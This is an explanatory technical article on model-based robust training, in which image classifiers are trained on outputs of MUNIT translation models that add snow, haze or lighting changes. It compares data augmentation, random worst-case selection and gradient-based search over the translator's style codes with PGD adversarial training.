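# Model-based robust training with image-to-image translation models of natural variation

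## Why adversarial training needs a model of snow, haze or staining

Model-based robust training prepares an image classifier for conditions that its labelled training images do not show. A classifier that learned traffic signs from clear photographs often fails in snow, and one that learned to read tissue slides from one hospital often fails on slides that another laboratory stained. These are examples of natural variation, which means changes in an image that come from weather, light, staining or similar causes and do not affect its correct label.

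Engineers first train a translation model, a network that takes any image and returns the same scene under the changed condition. They then train the classifier on the translated images, using the labels of the originals. Alexander Robey, Hamed Hassani and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania proposed this method in a May 2020 preprint, which they revised that November. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), has a chapter on it. The method builds on adversarial training, a technique for a rather different problem, and uses most of the same mathematics.

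### Ordinary training and adversarial training

To a classifier, an image x is a list of d numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072. The classifier has adjustable weights w, and a loss function ℓ(x, y; w) measures how badly it does on image x when the correct label is y. (The usual choice, cross-entropy, is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability.) Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest expected loss:

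$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\ell(x,y;w)\,\big]$$

Here D is the distribution that the images and labels come from, and E is the average over it. D is not known, so in practice one minimises the average loss over a finite set of labelled examples, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The formula gives no weight to images that D does not produce. If D consists of signs in clear weather, and two sets of weights do equally well on those, ERM does not favour either one, even if one of them is useless in snow.

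Adversarial training began as an answer to another weakness of ERM. Given a network trained this way, it is usually possible to find a change to the pixels, too small for a person to notice, that makes the network give a wrong label. The remedy is to train on the worst such change:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,w)\Big],\qquad \Delta=\{\delta\in\mathbb{R}^d:\ \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

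In this formula, δ is a list of d changes, one for each pixel value in the image, and Δ is the set of changes allowed. The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of a change, and ε is the largest size allowed. With p = ∞, a common choice, the norm is the largest change to any single value, so ε limits each value's change separately. The inner maximization finds the allowed change that hurts the classifier most, and the outer minimization finds weights that do well despite it. Researchers describe δ as chosen by an "adversary", but there need not be a real attacker.

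Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so the standard method is to approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD finds the direction in which a small change to δ would raise the loss most, moves δ one step that way, and returns it to the nearest allowed point if it has left Δ. After a fixed number of these rounds, training adjusts the classifier's weights one step to lower the loss on the resulting image. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of the model-based method at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, used ten rounds with a step size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to eight levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

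### How far away snow is

A bound of eight levels is too small to cover snow or changes in light. A snowflake in front of a dark sign might raise a pixel's value by 180 levels, from 60 to 240. In their experiments on photographed house numbers, Robey, Hassani and Pappas counted an image as dark if its mean pixel value was below 60 and as bright if it was above 180. Turning a dark image into a bright one therefore means raising its mean by more than 120 levels, over fifteen times the change the bound allows in any single pixel.

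Raising ε too far makes the labels unreliable, because the bound is also what keeps the label correct. At ε = 128/255, the allowed set around every image contains the uniform mid-grey picture, since no pixel value is more than 128 levels from the middle of the scale. A stop sign and a speed limit sign then share an allowed image, and no classifier can label it correctly for both. Even at much smaller values of ε, most of the changes within the bound are static, and hardly any look like weather. The shape of the pixel bound is as much a problem as its size, because it treats all directions of change alike, while snow moves an image a long way in a few particular directions.

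Experiments disagree on whether pixel-based adversarial training helps in bad weather. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that adversarial training with p = ∞ can strongly lower accuracy on corrupted images, especially under fog and altered contrast. This contradicted two earlier studies, which had found an improvement on other datasets. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021) partly reconciles these findings by showing that, with a well-chosen ε, adversarial training improves both accuracy and calibration (the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right) on corrupted versions of two standard image collections. The paper reports further gains from measuring the size of a change with a learned index of perceptual similarity instead of raw pixel differences, which is another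 way to address the problem of shape.

The choice of ε therefore matters for comparisons in the model-based literature, where PGD training usually uses the conventional 8/255. At that setting, PGD training did not help the Lincoln Laboratory's classifier in the worst rain. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues measured 54.0% accuracy after PGD training, compared with 57.9% after ERM on clear images. A better-tuned ε might have narrowed or reversed that gap.

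### Putting a model inside the maximum

Robey, Hassani and Pappas kept the min-max form and replaced the addition x + δ with a function:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(G(x,\delta),\,y;\,w)\Big]$$

G(x, δ) is the translation model, which its inventors call a "model of natural variation". It takes an image x and a setting δ and returns another image of the same size. δ now denotes a nuisance parameter, a short vector that sets how G alters the picture, such as whether a sunny street gets a dusting of snow or a blizzard. The nuisance space Δ is the set of settings that training may use. The inner maximum is the classifier's loss under the worst setting for this image, and the outer minimization chooses weights that reduce that loss. In practice the maximum again can't be computed exactly, so training either samples settings at random or searches for ones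 that give a high loss.

Ordinary adversarial training is the special case of model-based training in which G(x, δ) = x + δ and Δ is the set of pixel changes with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. In this sense, it already uses a model of how images vary, but one that represents the effects of weather poorly.

Both versions pair the altered image with the old label y, which assumes that the alteration doesn't change the correct label. Robey explicitly considers only models G that preserve the label for every δ in Δ. Under a pixel bound, a small ε nearly guarantees this, but a translation model has no such safeguard. If it smears the digits on a speed-limit sign while adding snow, the objective will penalize the classifier for failing to read an illegible sign, and a search for the highest loss will tend to select such images. Even a classifier that solved the objective perfectly would be guaranteed correct only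 on images G can produce, so its usefulness on a winter road would depend on how closely those images resemble real winter roads.

For some changes, G has an explicit formula. Rotation is G(x, δ) = R(δ)x, where R(δ) is a rotation matrix and δ is an angle between 0 and 2π. To change the background colour of a handwritten digit, G paints every near-black pixel with the colour δ, a triple of red, green and blue values. Known models still need some care over Δ, since a half turn makes a 6 into a 9, but one can foresee this and narrow the range of angles. Researchers have also built some known transformations, including rotations, into the network's architecture, so that the output changes predictably when the input rotates.

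There is no such formula for snow. Physics determines where the flakes fall, how they cover an edge and how grey light changes a red border, but calculating these effects for each photograph would require far more knowledge of the scene than the photograph contains. Haze and differences in tissue stain present much the same difficulty. For changes like these, the proposal is to learn G from examples with an image-to-image translation network before training the classifier. The training objective does not depend on how G was obtained, so the same training code can use either a rotation matrix or a learned model of snow.

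It helps to picture what the maximum searches over. For a fixed image x, the images within reach are

$$B(x)=\{\,x' :\ x'=G(x,\delta)\ \text{for some}\ \delta\in\Delta\,\}$$

If δ consists of q numbers, those numbers determine each image in B(x), so for a smooth G the set has at most q dimensions, however many pixels the images have. Robey describes it as a manifold, a curved surface inside the space of all possible images. In the 2020 experiments, q was 2 for house numbers and 8 for ImageNet photographs, which have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values each. The pixel bound instead defines a tiny region around x that extends in all 150,528 directions. B(x) has far fewer dimensions but can include images far from x, such as the same scene in a blizzard if G can generate it.

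In a space of two or eight dimensions, a few random draws give a fair idea of which settings are hard for the classifier, whereas random pixel noise in 150,528 dimensions almost never finds the most damaging change. However, training covers only the variations that G can produce. If G has only learned light snow, B(x) may contain no blizzard, and if q is too small for the condition, some of the ways snow can look will be left out. Robey, Hassani and Pappas chose q to keep the space small enough to search but large enough to express the condition.

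### The data it needs and the tests it faces

Domain A contains the images without the change, and domain B contains the images with it. Training the classifier requires labelled images from A. Training G requires images from both domains, but they need no labels and can be unpaired, so nobody has to find the same sign from the same spot in both sunshine and snow. This is most of the method's practical appeal, because a car with a camera can collect unlabelled winter footage cheaply, while paired photographs of one scene in two kinds of weather are scarce and labelling takes human time.

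The experiments repeatedly use four image datasets. SVHN consists of digits from photographs of house numbers. GTSRB is a German traffic-sign benchmark. *CURE-TSR* (2017) points out that GTSRB was recorded in the daytime, and introduces a dataset, also called CURE-TSR, to supply the missing conditions. This dataset shows real and simulated traffic signs under snow, rain, haze, darkness, dirt on the lens and other disturbances, each at five levels of severity. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues count 14 classes of sign, 12 types of condition and about 2.2 million images, and use severity 0 for the clear test images. ImageNet-C adds programmed corruptions such as fog, frost and snow, also at five severities, to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of images of everyday objects and animals.

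The weather in *CURE-TSR* and ImageNet-C is artificial. *CURE-TSR* added it with Adobe After Effects, a commercial effects program, and ImageNet-C's corruptions come from published code. The procedure for making this snow is therefore known, although the translation model isn't given it. A good score shows that the model has learned to imitate software effects, and real snow may be harder to imitate. The differences in brightness and contrast in SVHN and GTSRB are real, because Robey, Hassani and Pappas sorted the existing photographs by their pixel values and called one end of the range A and the other B.

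Besides ERM and PGD training, the comparisons include AugMix and ADDA. AugMix alters each training image with random mixtures of hand-written operations, and in its original form also rewards the classifier for giving consistent predictions across the altered copies. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used a somewhat reduced version, with the ordinary loss and no consistency term. ADDA, short for Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation, starts from a classifier trained on A and adjusts its feature-extracting layers until a second network can no longer distinguish the features of B images from those of A images. It is the closest match in terms of data, since it also uses labelled A images and unlabelled B images. But ADDA adapts one classifier to one set of B images, so a new classification task requires collecting B images for that task and starting again. Once trained, a translation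 model is separate from the classifier and can in principle add its snow to any photograph.

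## How a translation network learns a condition from unpaired images

Suppose an engineer wants to train G from one folder of clear traffic signs and another of snowy ones. The pictures are unpaired, so there is no correct image to compare each output with. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) therefore defines the goal in terms of whole collections of images.

### Matching one collection to another

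Let P_A and P_B be the distributions of images in domains A and B, and let P_Δ be a simple distribution over settings δ, for instance a uniform or a Gaussian one. Draw an image x from P_A, draw δ independently from P_Δ, and compute G(x, δ). Doing this over and over gives a distribution of translated images, which mathematicians call the push-forward of P_A × P_Δ under G and write with the sign #. The goal is

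$$P_B = G\,\#\,(P_A\times P_\Delta)$$

In other words, the translated pictures as a group should be statistically the same as the real snowy ones. A network with adjustable weights θ can only approximate this, so training looks for the weights that bring the two distributions closest together:

$$\theta^\star\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ d\big(P_B,\ G_\theta\,\#\,(P_A\times P_\Delta)\big)$$

Here d measures the distance between two distributions. Robey and colleagues give two standard examples, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance. The random δ accounts for information that a snowy picture needs but x lacks. A clear-day photograph does not show how hard it might have snowed, so many different snowy pictures are compatible with it.

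Under the formula, every difference between the two collections counts as part of the condition. If the snowy pictures came from a different camera, G would have to reproduce that camera's colours along with the snow. Robey and colleagues assume that A and B come from a common dataset, which should keep such differences small.

More seriously, some useless networks also satisfy the formula. G could ignore x and use δ to produce a random snowy scene. Its outputs would match P_B but have nothing to do with the sign in the input. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) describe the mapping as highly under-constrained for this reason and add a further requirement. Matching distributions does not ensure that an image keeps its label, so only the network's design and its other losses can help preserve it.

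### Content codes and style codes

Robey and colleagues used a network called MUNIT for most of their experiments. Huang, Liu and colleagues at Cornell University and NVIDIA introduced it in *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2018). MUNIT is based on the assumption that every image arises from two codes, a content code c from a set that both domains share and a style code s from a set specific to one domain. Huang and colleagues use "content" for the underlying spatial structure of an image and "style" for how that structure is rendered. For a snowy sign, the content would include the outline of the sign and the symbol on it, and the style would include the amount of snow and the greyness of the light.

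Robey and colleagues say that the content code also holds the label. Their method needs this to be true, but MUNIT's definition does not guarantee it, because what the content code keeps depends on what the two image collections have in common. When Huang and colleagues translated house cats into dogs, the outputs broadly kept the animal's pose and changed its species. That is the right result for those two domains, but a species classifier trained on the outputs with the old labels would have learned to label dogs as cats.

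Each domain has its own encoder, decoder and discriminator. The encoder for domain A, Enc_A, has two branches. The content branch, Enc_A^c, shrinks the picture with convolutional layers but preserves its layout. With the published layer sizes, a picture of 32 by 32 pixels becomes 256 maps of 8 by 8 numbers. The style branch, Enc_A^s, averages over all positions and returns a short vector (eight numbers in the original work). The decoder, Dec_A, rebuilds a picture from the content and style codes.

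The style code enters the decoder only through an operation called adaptive instance normalization:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(z,\gamma,\beta)=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}+\beta$$

In this formula, z is one map of numbers inside the decoder, and μ(z) and σ(z) are its mean and standard deviation. A small network computes γ and β from the style code, so the style code can scale or shift all the values in a map, but it can't change the top left corner differently from the bottom right. The content branch also normalizes its maps, but without γ and β. This removes the means and variances, which carry much of the information about style. The style branch skips normalization to keep them.

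The split between content and style is therefore partly built into the layers. It suits a change in brightness well, since brightness affects the whole picture. It suits snow less well, because the eight numbers in the style code can't record the position of every flake. The decoder has to place the flakes using the content maps and its own weights, and the style code can only change the general effect.

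To translate a clear image, MUNIT keeps its content code, discards its style code, draws a new style code from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and unit variance, and passes both to the decoder of the snowy domain. In the notation of model-based training,

$$G(x,\delta)=\mathrm{Dec}_B\big(\mathrm{Enc}_A^c(x),\ \delta\big)$$

The nuisance parameter δ is a style code of domain B, but classifier training samples it from a bounded box instead of the whole Gaussian.

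### One stop sign in three kinds of snow

Suppose x is a clear 32 by 32 pixel picture of a stop sign. The content branch of Enc_A converts x into the 8 by 8 maps, which should preserve the octagon, the lettering and the background. The style code of x might reflect strong midday light, but translation does not use this code.

A random number generator produces three settings, δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃, of eight numbers each. The decoder for B uses δ₁ to compute values for γ and β, applies them to the content maps, and enlarges the result into a picture, perhaps of a stop sign with a few pale flecks across it. It repeats this with δ₂ and δ₃, using the same content maps. The second picture might show dense snow that hides part of the lettering, and the third might show moderate snow in flat grey light. The classifier trains on all three pictures with the label "stop".

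The encoder needs to run only once for this photograph, and each further version takes one pass through the decoder. Nobody specifies which of the eight numbers controls how heavy the snow is, and there may be no single number that does. The only way to see what a setting looks like is to decode it. For the simulated snow in CURE-TSR, Robey and colleagues show one clear sign next to six translations of it at random values of δ.

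### The four losses

At the start of training, the weights are random and the two codes have no meaning. Training with MUNIT's four losses gives them meaning. The formulas below cover one direction, and each loss has a second term with A and B exchanged.

The image reconstruction loss encodes a picture, decodes it again within the same domain, and adds up the absolute differences from the original:

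$$\mathcal{L}_x=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\mathrm{Dec}_A(\mathrm{Enc}_A(x_A))-x_A\big\|_1$$

It prevents the codes from leaving out parts of the picture. Huang and colleagues chose absolute differences because these encourage sharp images.

The content reconstruction loss applies to translated pictures. It encodes the snowy version with the encoder for B and compares the resulting content code with the one that went in:

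$$\mathcal{L}_c=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\mathrm{Enc}_B^c(\mathrm{Dec}_B(c_A,s_B))-c_A\big\|_1$$

This loss rules out a network that returns a random snowy scene, because the encoder could not recover the original's content from that scene. It is the only one of the four losses that ties a translated picture to the photograph it came from. However, it compares codes that MUNIT itself computes, and no classifier checks that the sign is still legible.

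The style reconstruction loss does the same for the style code:

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\mathrm{Enc}_B^s(\mathrm{Dec}_B(c_A,s_B))-s_B\big\|_1$$

The encoder has to recover the random style code s_B from the generated picture, so different codes must produce different pictures. Without this requirement, the decoder could add the same snow whatever the code was.

The adversarial loss makes the translations look like real members of B. It comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images while another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. The discriminator D_B returns the probability that a picture is a real image from B:

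$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GAN}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-D_B(\mathrm{Dec}_B(c_A,s_B))\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\log D_B(x_B)\big]$$

Training adjusts D_B to raise this quantity, and adjusts the encoders and decoders to lower it. This loss takes the place of the distance d in the learning goal. If p_B and p_G are the densities of real and translated pictures, the best possible discriminator is D_B(x) = p_B(x) / (p_B(x) + p_G(x)), and substituting it gives

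$$\max_{D_B}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GAN}}=2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_B,\,p_G)-\log 4$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two distributions and is zero only when they are equal. When they are equal, the best discriminator returns ½ for every picture, and the loss is 2 log ½ = −log 4. So, in theory, lowering the adversarial loss brings the push-forward distribution closer to P_B. In practice, the discriminator is never perfect, and Huang and colleagues trained with a least-squares variant of the loss, to which this equation does not apply exactly.

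With both directions included in each term, the full problem is

$$\min_{\mathrm{Enc},\,\mathrm{Dec}}\ \max_{D_A,\,D_B}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GAN}}+\lambda_x\mathcal{L}_x+\lambda_c\mathcal{L}_c+\lambda_s\mathcal{L}_s$$

Huang and colleagues set the weights to λₓ = 10, λ_c = 1 and λ_s = 1 and used a batch size of 1. Robey and colleagues kept all four values, as well as the layer designs and the initial learning rate of 0.0001.

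Huang and colleagues removed the reconstruction losses one at a time to see what each contributes. The task was to turn outline drawings of shoes and handbags into photographs. For each comparison, they asked 500 questions, and five online workers answered each one. The workers saw a drawing and two outputs and chose the output that looked more accurate. To measure diversity, Huang and colleagues took 1,900 pairs of outputs, each pair from a single drawing, and averaged the distance between them on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. The table also includes Zhu and colleagues' CycleGAN.

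| Network | Preferred to full MUNIT (shoes) | Diversity (shoes) | Preferred to full MUNIT (handbags) | Diversity (handbags) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full MUNIT | 50.0% (by definition) | 0.109 | 50.0% (by definition) | 0.175 |
| No image reconstruction | 6.0% | 0.213 | 29.0% | 0.191 |
| No content reconstruction | 20.7% | 0.172 | 9.3% | 0.185 |
| No style reconstruction | 28.6% | 0.070 | 24.6% | 0.139 |
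| CycleGAN | 36.0% | 0.010 | 40.8% | 0.012 |
| CycleGAN with added noise | 29.5% | 0.016 | 45.1% | 0.011 |

Without the image or content reconstruction loss, the outputs became more diverse but much worse, so a high diversity score alone does not show that the outputs are good. Without the style reconstruction loss, many outputs for the same drawing were almost identical. These results come from images of shoes and handbags, and the best balance between the losses could differ for weather. They also reflect which images people prefer, which may not be the ones that help a classifier.

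### Why one snowy version per photograph is not enough

CycleGAN trains one network, G, from A to B and another, F, from B to A. Besides an adversarial loss, it has a cycle consistency loss, which penalizes any difference between F(G(x)) and x. This ties each output to its input, but the basic method has no δ, so it learns only one-to-one mappings. *Augmented CycleGAN* (2018) identifies this as a major limitation and adds random variables to both domains to overcome it.

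The inner maximum in model-based training is taken over B(x), the set of images the translator can produce from x. A one-to-one translator would produce only one image, so there would be no worst case to search for. One could still add that image to the training data, but the classifier would train on each sign in only one kind of snow.

Feeding random noise into CycleGAN does not solve the problem. In the table, it raised the diversity of the shoes only from 0.010 to 0.016 and left that of the handbags unchanged. Huang and colleagues prove that if cycle consistency holds exactly and the distributions match, each image can have only one translation, whatever the noise. Suppose a clear photograph x has two possible snowy translations, x′ and x″. The cycle that starts in A requires both to translate back to x. The cycle that starts in B then requires x to translate to x′ with certainty, because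 x′ must return to itself after passing through x. The same holds for x″, so x′ and x″ must be the same picture.

MUNIT satisfies a weaker condition. At the optimum of its losses, a photograph translated to the snowy domain and back returns unchanged if the return translation uses the photograph's original style code. The translation to the snowy domain can use any snowy style code, so one clear photograph can have many snowy versions. Using images from driving videos, Huang and colleagues produced winter scenes with different amounts of snow from a single summer scene, but they show only example pictures and give no measurements for this result.

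MUNIT produces more diverse images because it separates content from style. UNIT, which MUNIT builds on, assumes that corresponding images in the two domains share their entire code, and it scored only 0.011 for diversity on the shoes. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, describes MUNIT as a revision of that assumption and mentions a parallel method that also separates the two codes but combines them differently. Robey and colleagues think several such architectures would have worked for their purpose, and say they used only MUNIT for simplicity.

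MUNIT learns to translate in both directions, but model-based training uses only the direction from A to B, because only the clear images have labels. The other half of the network is still needed while MUNIT trains, because the encoder for B recovers the codes in the content and style losses. After that, G needs only the content branch of Enc_A and the decoder Dec_B. Robey and colleagues leave uses of the reverse translation to future work.

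### Generators that need other data

MUNIT needs two unlabelled collections of images, which don't have to be enormous. For one experiment, Huang and colleagues gathered 3,253 summer and 2,385 winter photographs of Yosemite. Other generators can also learn a set of changes, but from different data.

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, require pairs of images, an original x and a changed version of it. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, in which an encoder takes both images and compresses the change into a code z, and a decoder g rebuilds the changed image from x and z. The allowed changed versions of x are all the images g(z, x) where z has length at most ε. For one experiment they made the pairs by applying 12 programmed corruptions to small photographs, and for another they used about a thousand real scenes, each photographed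 under 25 lighting conditions.

Paired images make it possible to test the generator directly. Given a photograph and its real changed version, Wong and Kolter can search the allowed codes for the output closest to the real one and measure the difference. Unpaired data does not allow this test, because there is no real snowy version of the clear photograph to compare with. Pairs also make it possible to train the classifier on the changed images without a generator, and using a generator improved on this in only one of two experiments. In the experiment with programmed corruptions, training on random outputs of the generator gave 90.5% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 87.7% for training on the corrupted images themselves. In the lighting experiment, where the task was to mark the materials in a scene, training on the real images gave 45.2%, compared with 41.5% for training on the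 generator's outputs.

*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that needs neither pairs nor a second domain. It uses StyleGAN, a generator that learns from a single collection of images and builds each image from a series of codes. In pictures of faces, the coarse codes affect things like pose and the fine codes mainly affect colour. The method keeps the coarse codes of a labelled image and replaces its fine codes with others that StyleGAN can generate. A separate optimization first has to find codes that reproduce each labelled image, and the method has to assume that the fine codes don't affect the label.

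The training images must already contain the variation, so a StyleGAN trained only on clear traffic signs could not generate snowy ones. The proportions of each variation also matter. In a test with red, green and blue digits, Gowal and colleagues trained a linear classifier on randomly mixed images and measured 88.6% accuracy when StyleGAN had learned from a balanced collection. When 99.9% of the digits were red, random mixing rarely produced the other two colours, and accuracy fell to 53.6%.

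## How training searches for hard translated images

Classifier training has to choose which settings δ of the translation model to use. Under the min-max objective, it must find the worst setting for every image. Robey and colleagues point out that for a neural network this problem is nonconvex in the weights and nonconcave in δ, so a step-by-step search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. They propose three approximate methods: model-based data augmentation (MDA), model-based robust training (MRT) and model-based adversarial training (MAT). All three can use only settings from the nuisance space Δ, so its size and shape limit which translated images they can find.

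### The box of settings

Besides the two-number settings for house numbers and the eight-number settings for ImageNet, Robey and colleagues used eight numbers for GTSRB traffic signs, which they resized to 64 by 64 pixels. Each number lies between −1 and 1:

$$\Delta=[-1,1]^q$$

This is a square for q = 2 and an eight-dimensional cube for q = 8. They write that they used this range in every experiment, but earlier in the paper they give [0, 1]⁸ for a gallery of sample translations, which has only 1/256 of the larger cube's volume. They call the choice of range "not fundamental" and leave other ranges to future work.

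MUNIT, however, trained on style codes from a standard Gaussian, many of which lie outside this box. A single Gaussian number falls between −1 and 1 with probability 0.683, so the share of codes that fall inside the box is

$$0.683^2\approx 0.47\quad (q=2),\qquad 0.683^8\approx 0.047\quad (q=8)$$

In two dimensions, the box covers almost half of the codes that MUNIT learned to turn into images. In eight dimensions, it covers less than 5%, and [0, 1]⁸ would cover about 0.02%.

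Training can cover most levels of snow heaviness even though the box leaves out about 95% of Gaussian codes. Suppose that heaviness increases steadily along a unit vector u in the space of codes, so that it depends only on u·δ. With Gaussian codes, u·δ has a standard deviation of 1 for any q. How far the box reaches along u depends on u's direction. If only one of the eight numbers controls heaviness, the box stops at 1 and excludes the heaviest 16% of the snowfalls that MUNIT can produce. If all eight contribute equally, one corner of the box reaches √8 ≈ 2.83, and only about 0.2% of Gaussian codes go further than that.

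Random sampling may miss a blizzard even when one lies inside the box. When settings are drawn uniformly from the box, u·δ has a standard deviation of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 in every direction, so a corner at 2.83 is almost five standard deviations out. A classifier trained on random settings would then be exposed to a range of snow a little over half as wide as the one MUNIT learned, while a gradient-based search could reach the corner. This is only a rough guide to what the box leaves out, because a real decoder does not respond to its codes this simply and nobody has reported measuring how snow severity varies across the box.

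The decoder was also trained on few codes from the middle of the cube. In eight dimensions, the length of a Gaussian code is usually near 2.83, which is also the distance from the centre of the cube to a corner. A code drawn uniformly from the cube typically has a length of 1.63, and only about 5% of Gaussian codes are that short. The decoder may well still interpolate smoothly to short codes.

Robey and colleagues mention placing a probability distribution over δ as an alternative to a bounded box. MUNIT's own Gaussian is the obvious candidate for random sampling and would remove the mismatch. A search for the highest loss would still need a limit, or it could reach codes that the decoder was never trained on. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues keep a bounded space and add a severity parameter ρ, which limits how strongly training may vary an image.

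### MDA, MRT and MAT step by step

All three methods work on small batches of labelled clear images. Robey and colleagues used 64 images per batch in most experiments. On ImageNet they cut this to 32 for the model-based methods, because the graphics processor has to hold several copies of each image. The images in a batch are x₁, …, x_m, and their labels are y₁, …, y_m.

MDA does not look for hard settings at all. For each batch, it runs as follows:

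1. For every image xⱼ, draw k settings at random from Δ.
2. Translate xⱼ with each of these settings, which gives k changed images x₁ⱼ, …, x_kⱼ.
3. Add up the classifier's losses on the changed images and the clear originals:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell(x_{ij},y_j;w)+\lambda\,\ell(x_j,y_j;w)\Big]$$

4. Move the weights w one step in a direction that lowers this sum.

The default is k = 3. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the clear images, and its default is 1. The min-max objective has no term for clear images, but adversarial training often includes one to protect accuracy on unchanged images. The term is also useful here because a learned G always translates into domain B, so with λ = 0 the classifier would never train on a clear image.

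Apart from the loss on the clear images, MDA minimizes the average loss over Δ, whereas the min-max objective minimizes the maximum loss. The rationale is that a classifier trained on a wide variety of snow should handle most snowy images.

MRT draws random settings too, but keeps only the ones that give a high loss:

1. Set the highest loss so far to zero.
2. Draw one setting for every image in the batch, uniformly from Δ. Translate the images and add up the classifier's losses on them.
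3. If this total exceeds the highest so far, store the total and the settings that produced it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until k rounds are complete. The default is k = 10.
5. Translate each image with its stored setting δⱼ*, and move the weights one step to lower

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[\ell(G(x_j,\delta_j^*),y_j;w)+\lambda\,\ell(x_j,y_j;w)\Big]$$

With k = 1 there is nothing to select, and MRT and MDA become the same method.

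MAT replaces the random draws with a gradient search, as PGD training does for pixel changes:

1. Set δⱼ = 0 for every image.
2. Translate the batch, add up the losses, and compute how the total changes with each δⱼ.
3. Move each δⱼ in the direction that raises the loss, then return it to the box if it has left:

$$\delta_j\leftarrow\Pi_\Delta\big(\delta_j+\alpha\,\nabla_{\delta_j}\ell(G(x_j,\delta_j),y_j;w)\big)$$

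4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until k rounds are complete. The default is again k = 10.
5. Update the weights exactly as MRT does, using the final settings.

Here α is the step size, and Π_Δ is the projection onto Δ. For a box, the projection sets any coordinate above 1 to 1 and any below −1 to −1.

MDA and MRT need only the pictures that G produces. G could be a computer-graphics program, or any other procedure that turns an image and a setting into a new image. MAT also needs derivatives of G, because the chain rule gives

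$$\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell=J_G(\delta)^{\top}\,\nabla_{x'}\ell$$

where x′ = G(x, δ). The second factor shows how the loss reacts to each pixel value of the translated picture. J_G is a table of how each pixel value reacts to each coordinate of δ, with 3,072 rows and 8 columns for a 32 by 32 colour picture and an eight-number setting. MUNIT's decoder is a neural network, so standard software can compute the product without ever writing out the table. Most effects programs offer no derivatives, which rules out MAT for them.

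How well random draws compare with a gradient search depends on the size of the hard region. For a single image, the hardest of ten random settings is on average harder than 10/11, or 91%, of the settings in the box, in any number of dimensions. But the worst settings may occupy much less than the remaining 9%. If blizzards appear only when every coordinate of δ is positive, they fill a quarter of the square and 1/256 of the eight-dimensional cube. The probability that ten draws include at least one blizzard is then 94% in two dimensions and 4% in eight. A gradient search can reach the region without a lucky draw if the loss rises along the way.

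### What the search costs

The table shows the amount of work for one clear image in one batch. In the last column, k is the number of random draws and T is the number of gradient steps.

| Method | Translations during the search | Derivatives of G | Changed images in the weight update | Cost grows with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MDA, one draw | 1 | No | 1 | Constant |
| MDA, default | 3 | No | 3 | k |
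| MRT, default | 10 | No | 1 | k |
| MAT, default | 10 | Yes, at every step | 1 | T |

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used one draw per image for MDA, ten draws for MRT and ten steps for MAT. They trained on 19,610 clear signs from CURE-TSR for 100 epochs (full passes through the training images). MDA therefore had to produce about 2 million translations, and MRT and MAT about 20 million each in the search alone. MAT also backpropagates through the classifier and the decoder at every step, so each of its translations takes more computation than one of MRT's.

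The measured training times of these three methods fell in the expected order, with MAT the slowest, then MRT, then MDA. PGD training on pixels was faster than all three, and ERM was the fastest. Based on growth rates alone, it is surprising that PGD was faster than MDA, because PGD took ten gradient steps per batch while MDA made one translation per image. The reason is probably that the translator is much larger than the classifier, which has only two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, so one pass through the translator can take longer than ten through the classifier. The gap would probably shrink with a large classifier such as ResNet-50, which Robey and colleagues used for ImageNet.

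An engineer could further reduce the computation MDA needs during training by translating the images in advance, since its translation settings do not depend on the classifier. Storing a new snowy version of every CURE-TSR sign for each of the 100 epochs would take about 6 gigabytes, at one byte per colour value. MRT could draw candidates from the same store, but the current classifier would have to score them each time. MAT cannot use stored images because each of its steps depends on the classifier's current weights.

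The search adds computation only during training, because the finished classifier takes an ordinary photograph and doesn't use the translation model. Whether the search improves accuracy over MDA varies from one experiment to another.

### MRT selects whole batches

In both their paper's text and their patent on the method, Robey and colleagues describe MRT as trying several settings for each image and choosing the one with the highest loss for that image. The paper's pseudocode instead adds the losses over the whole batch before comparing them, so it keeps or discards the settings of all 64 images together.

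A batch of two signs and two draws is enough to show the difference:

| | Loss on sign 1 | Loss on sign 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First draw | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Second draw | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The pseudocode keeps the first draw for both signs because its total loss is 2.1, compared with 1.9 for the other draw. Sign 2 then contributes an easy picture with a loss of 0.1, although the other draw produced a harder one. Choosing separately for each sign would give losses of 2.0 and 1.4, a total of 3.4.

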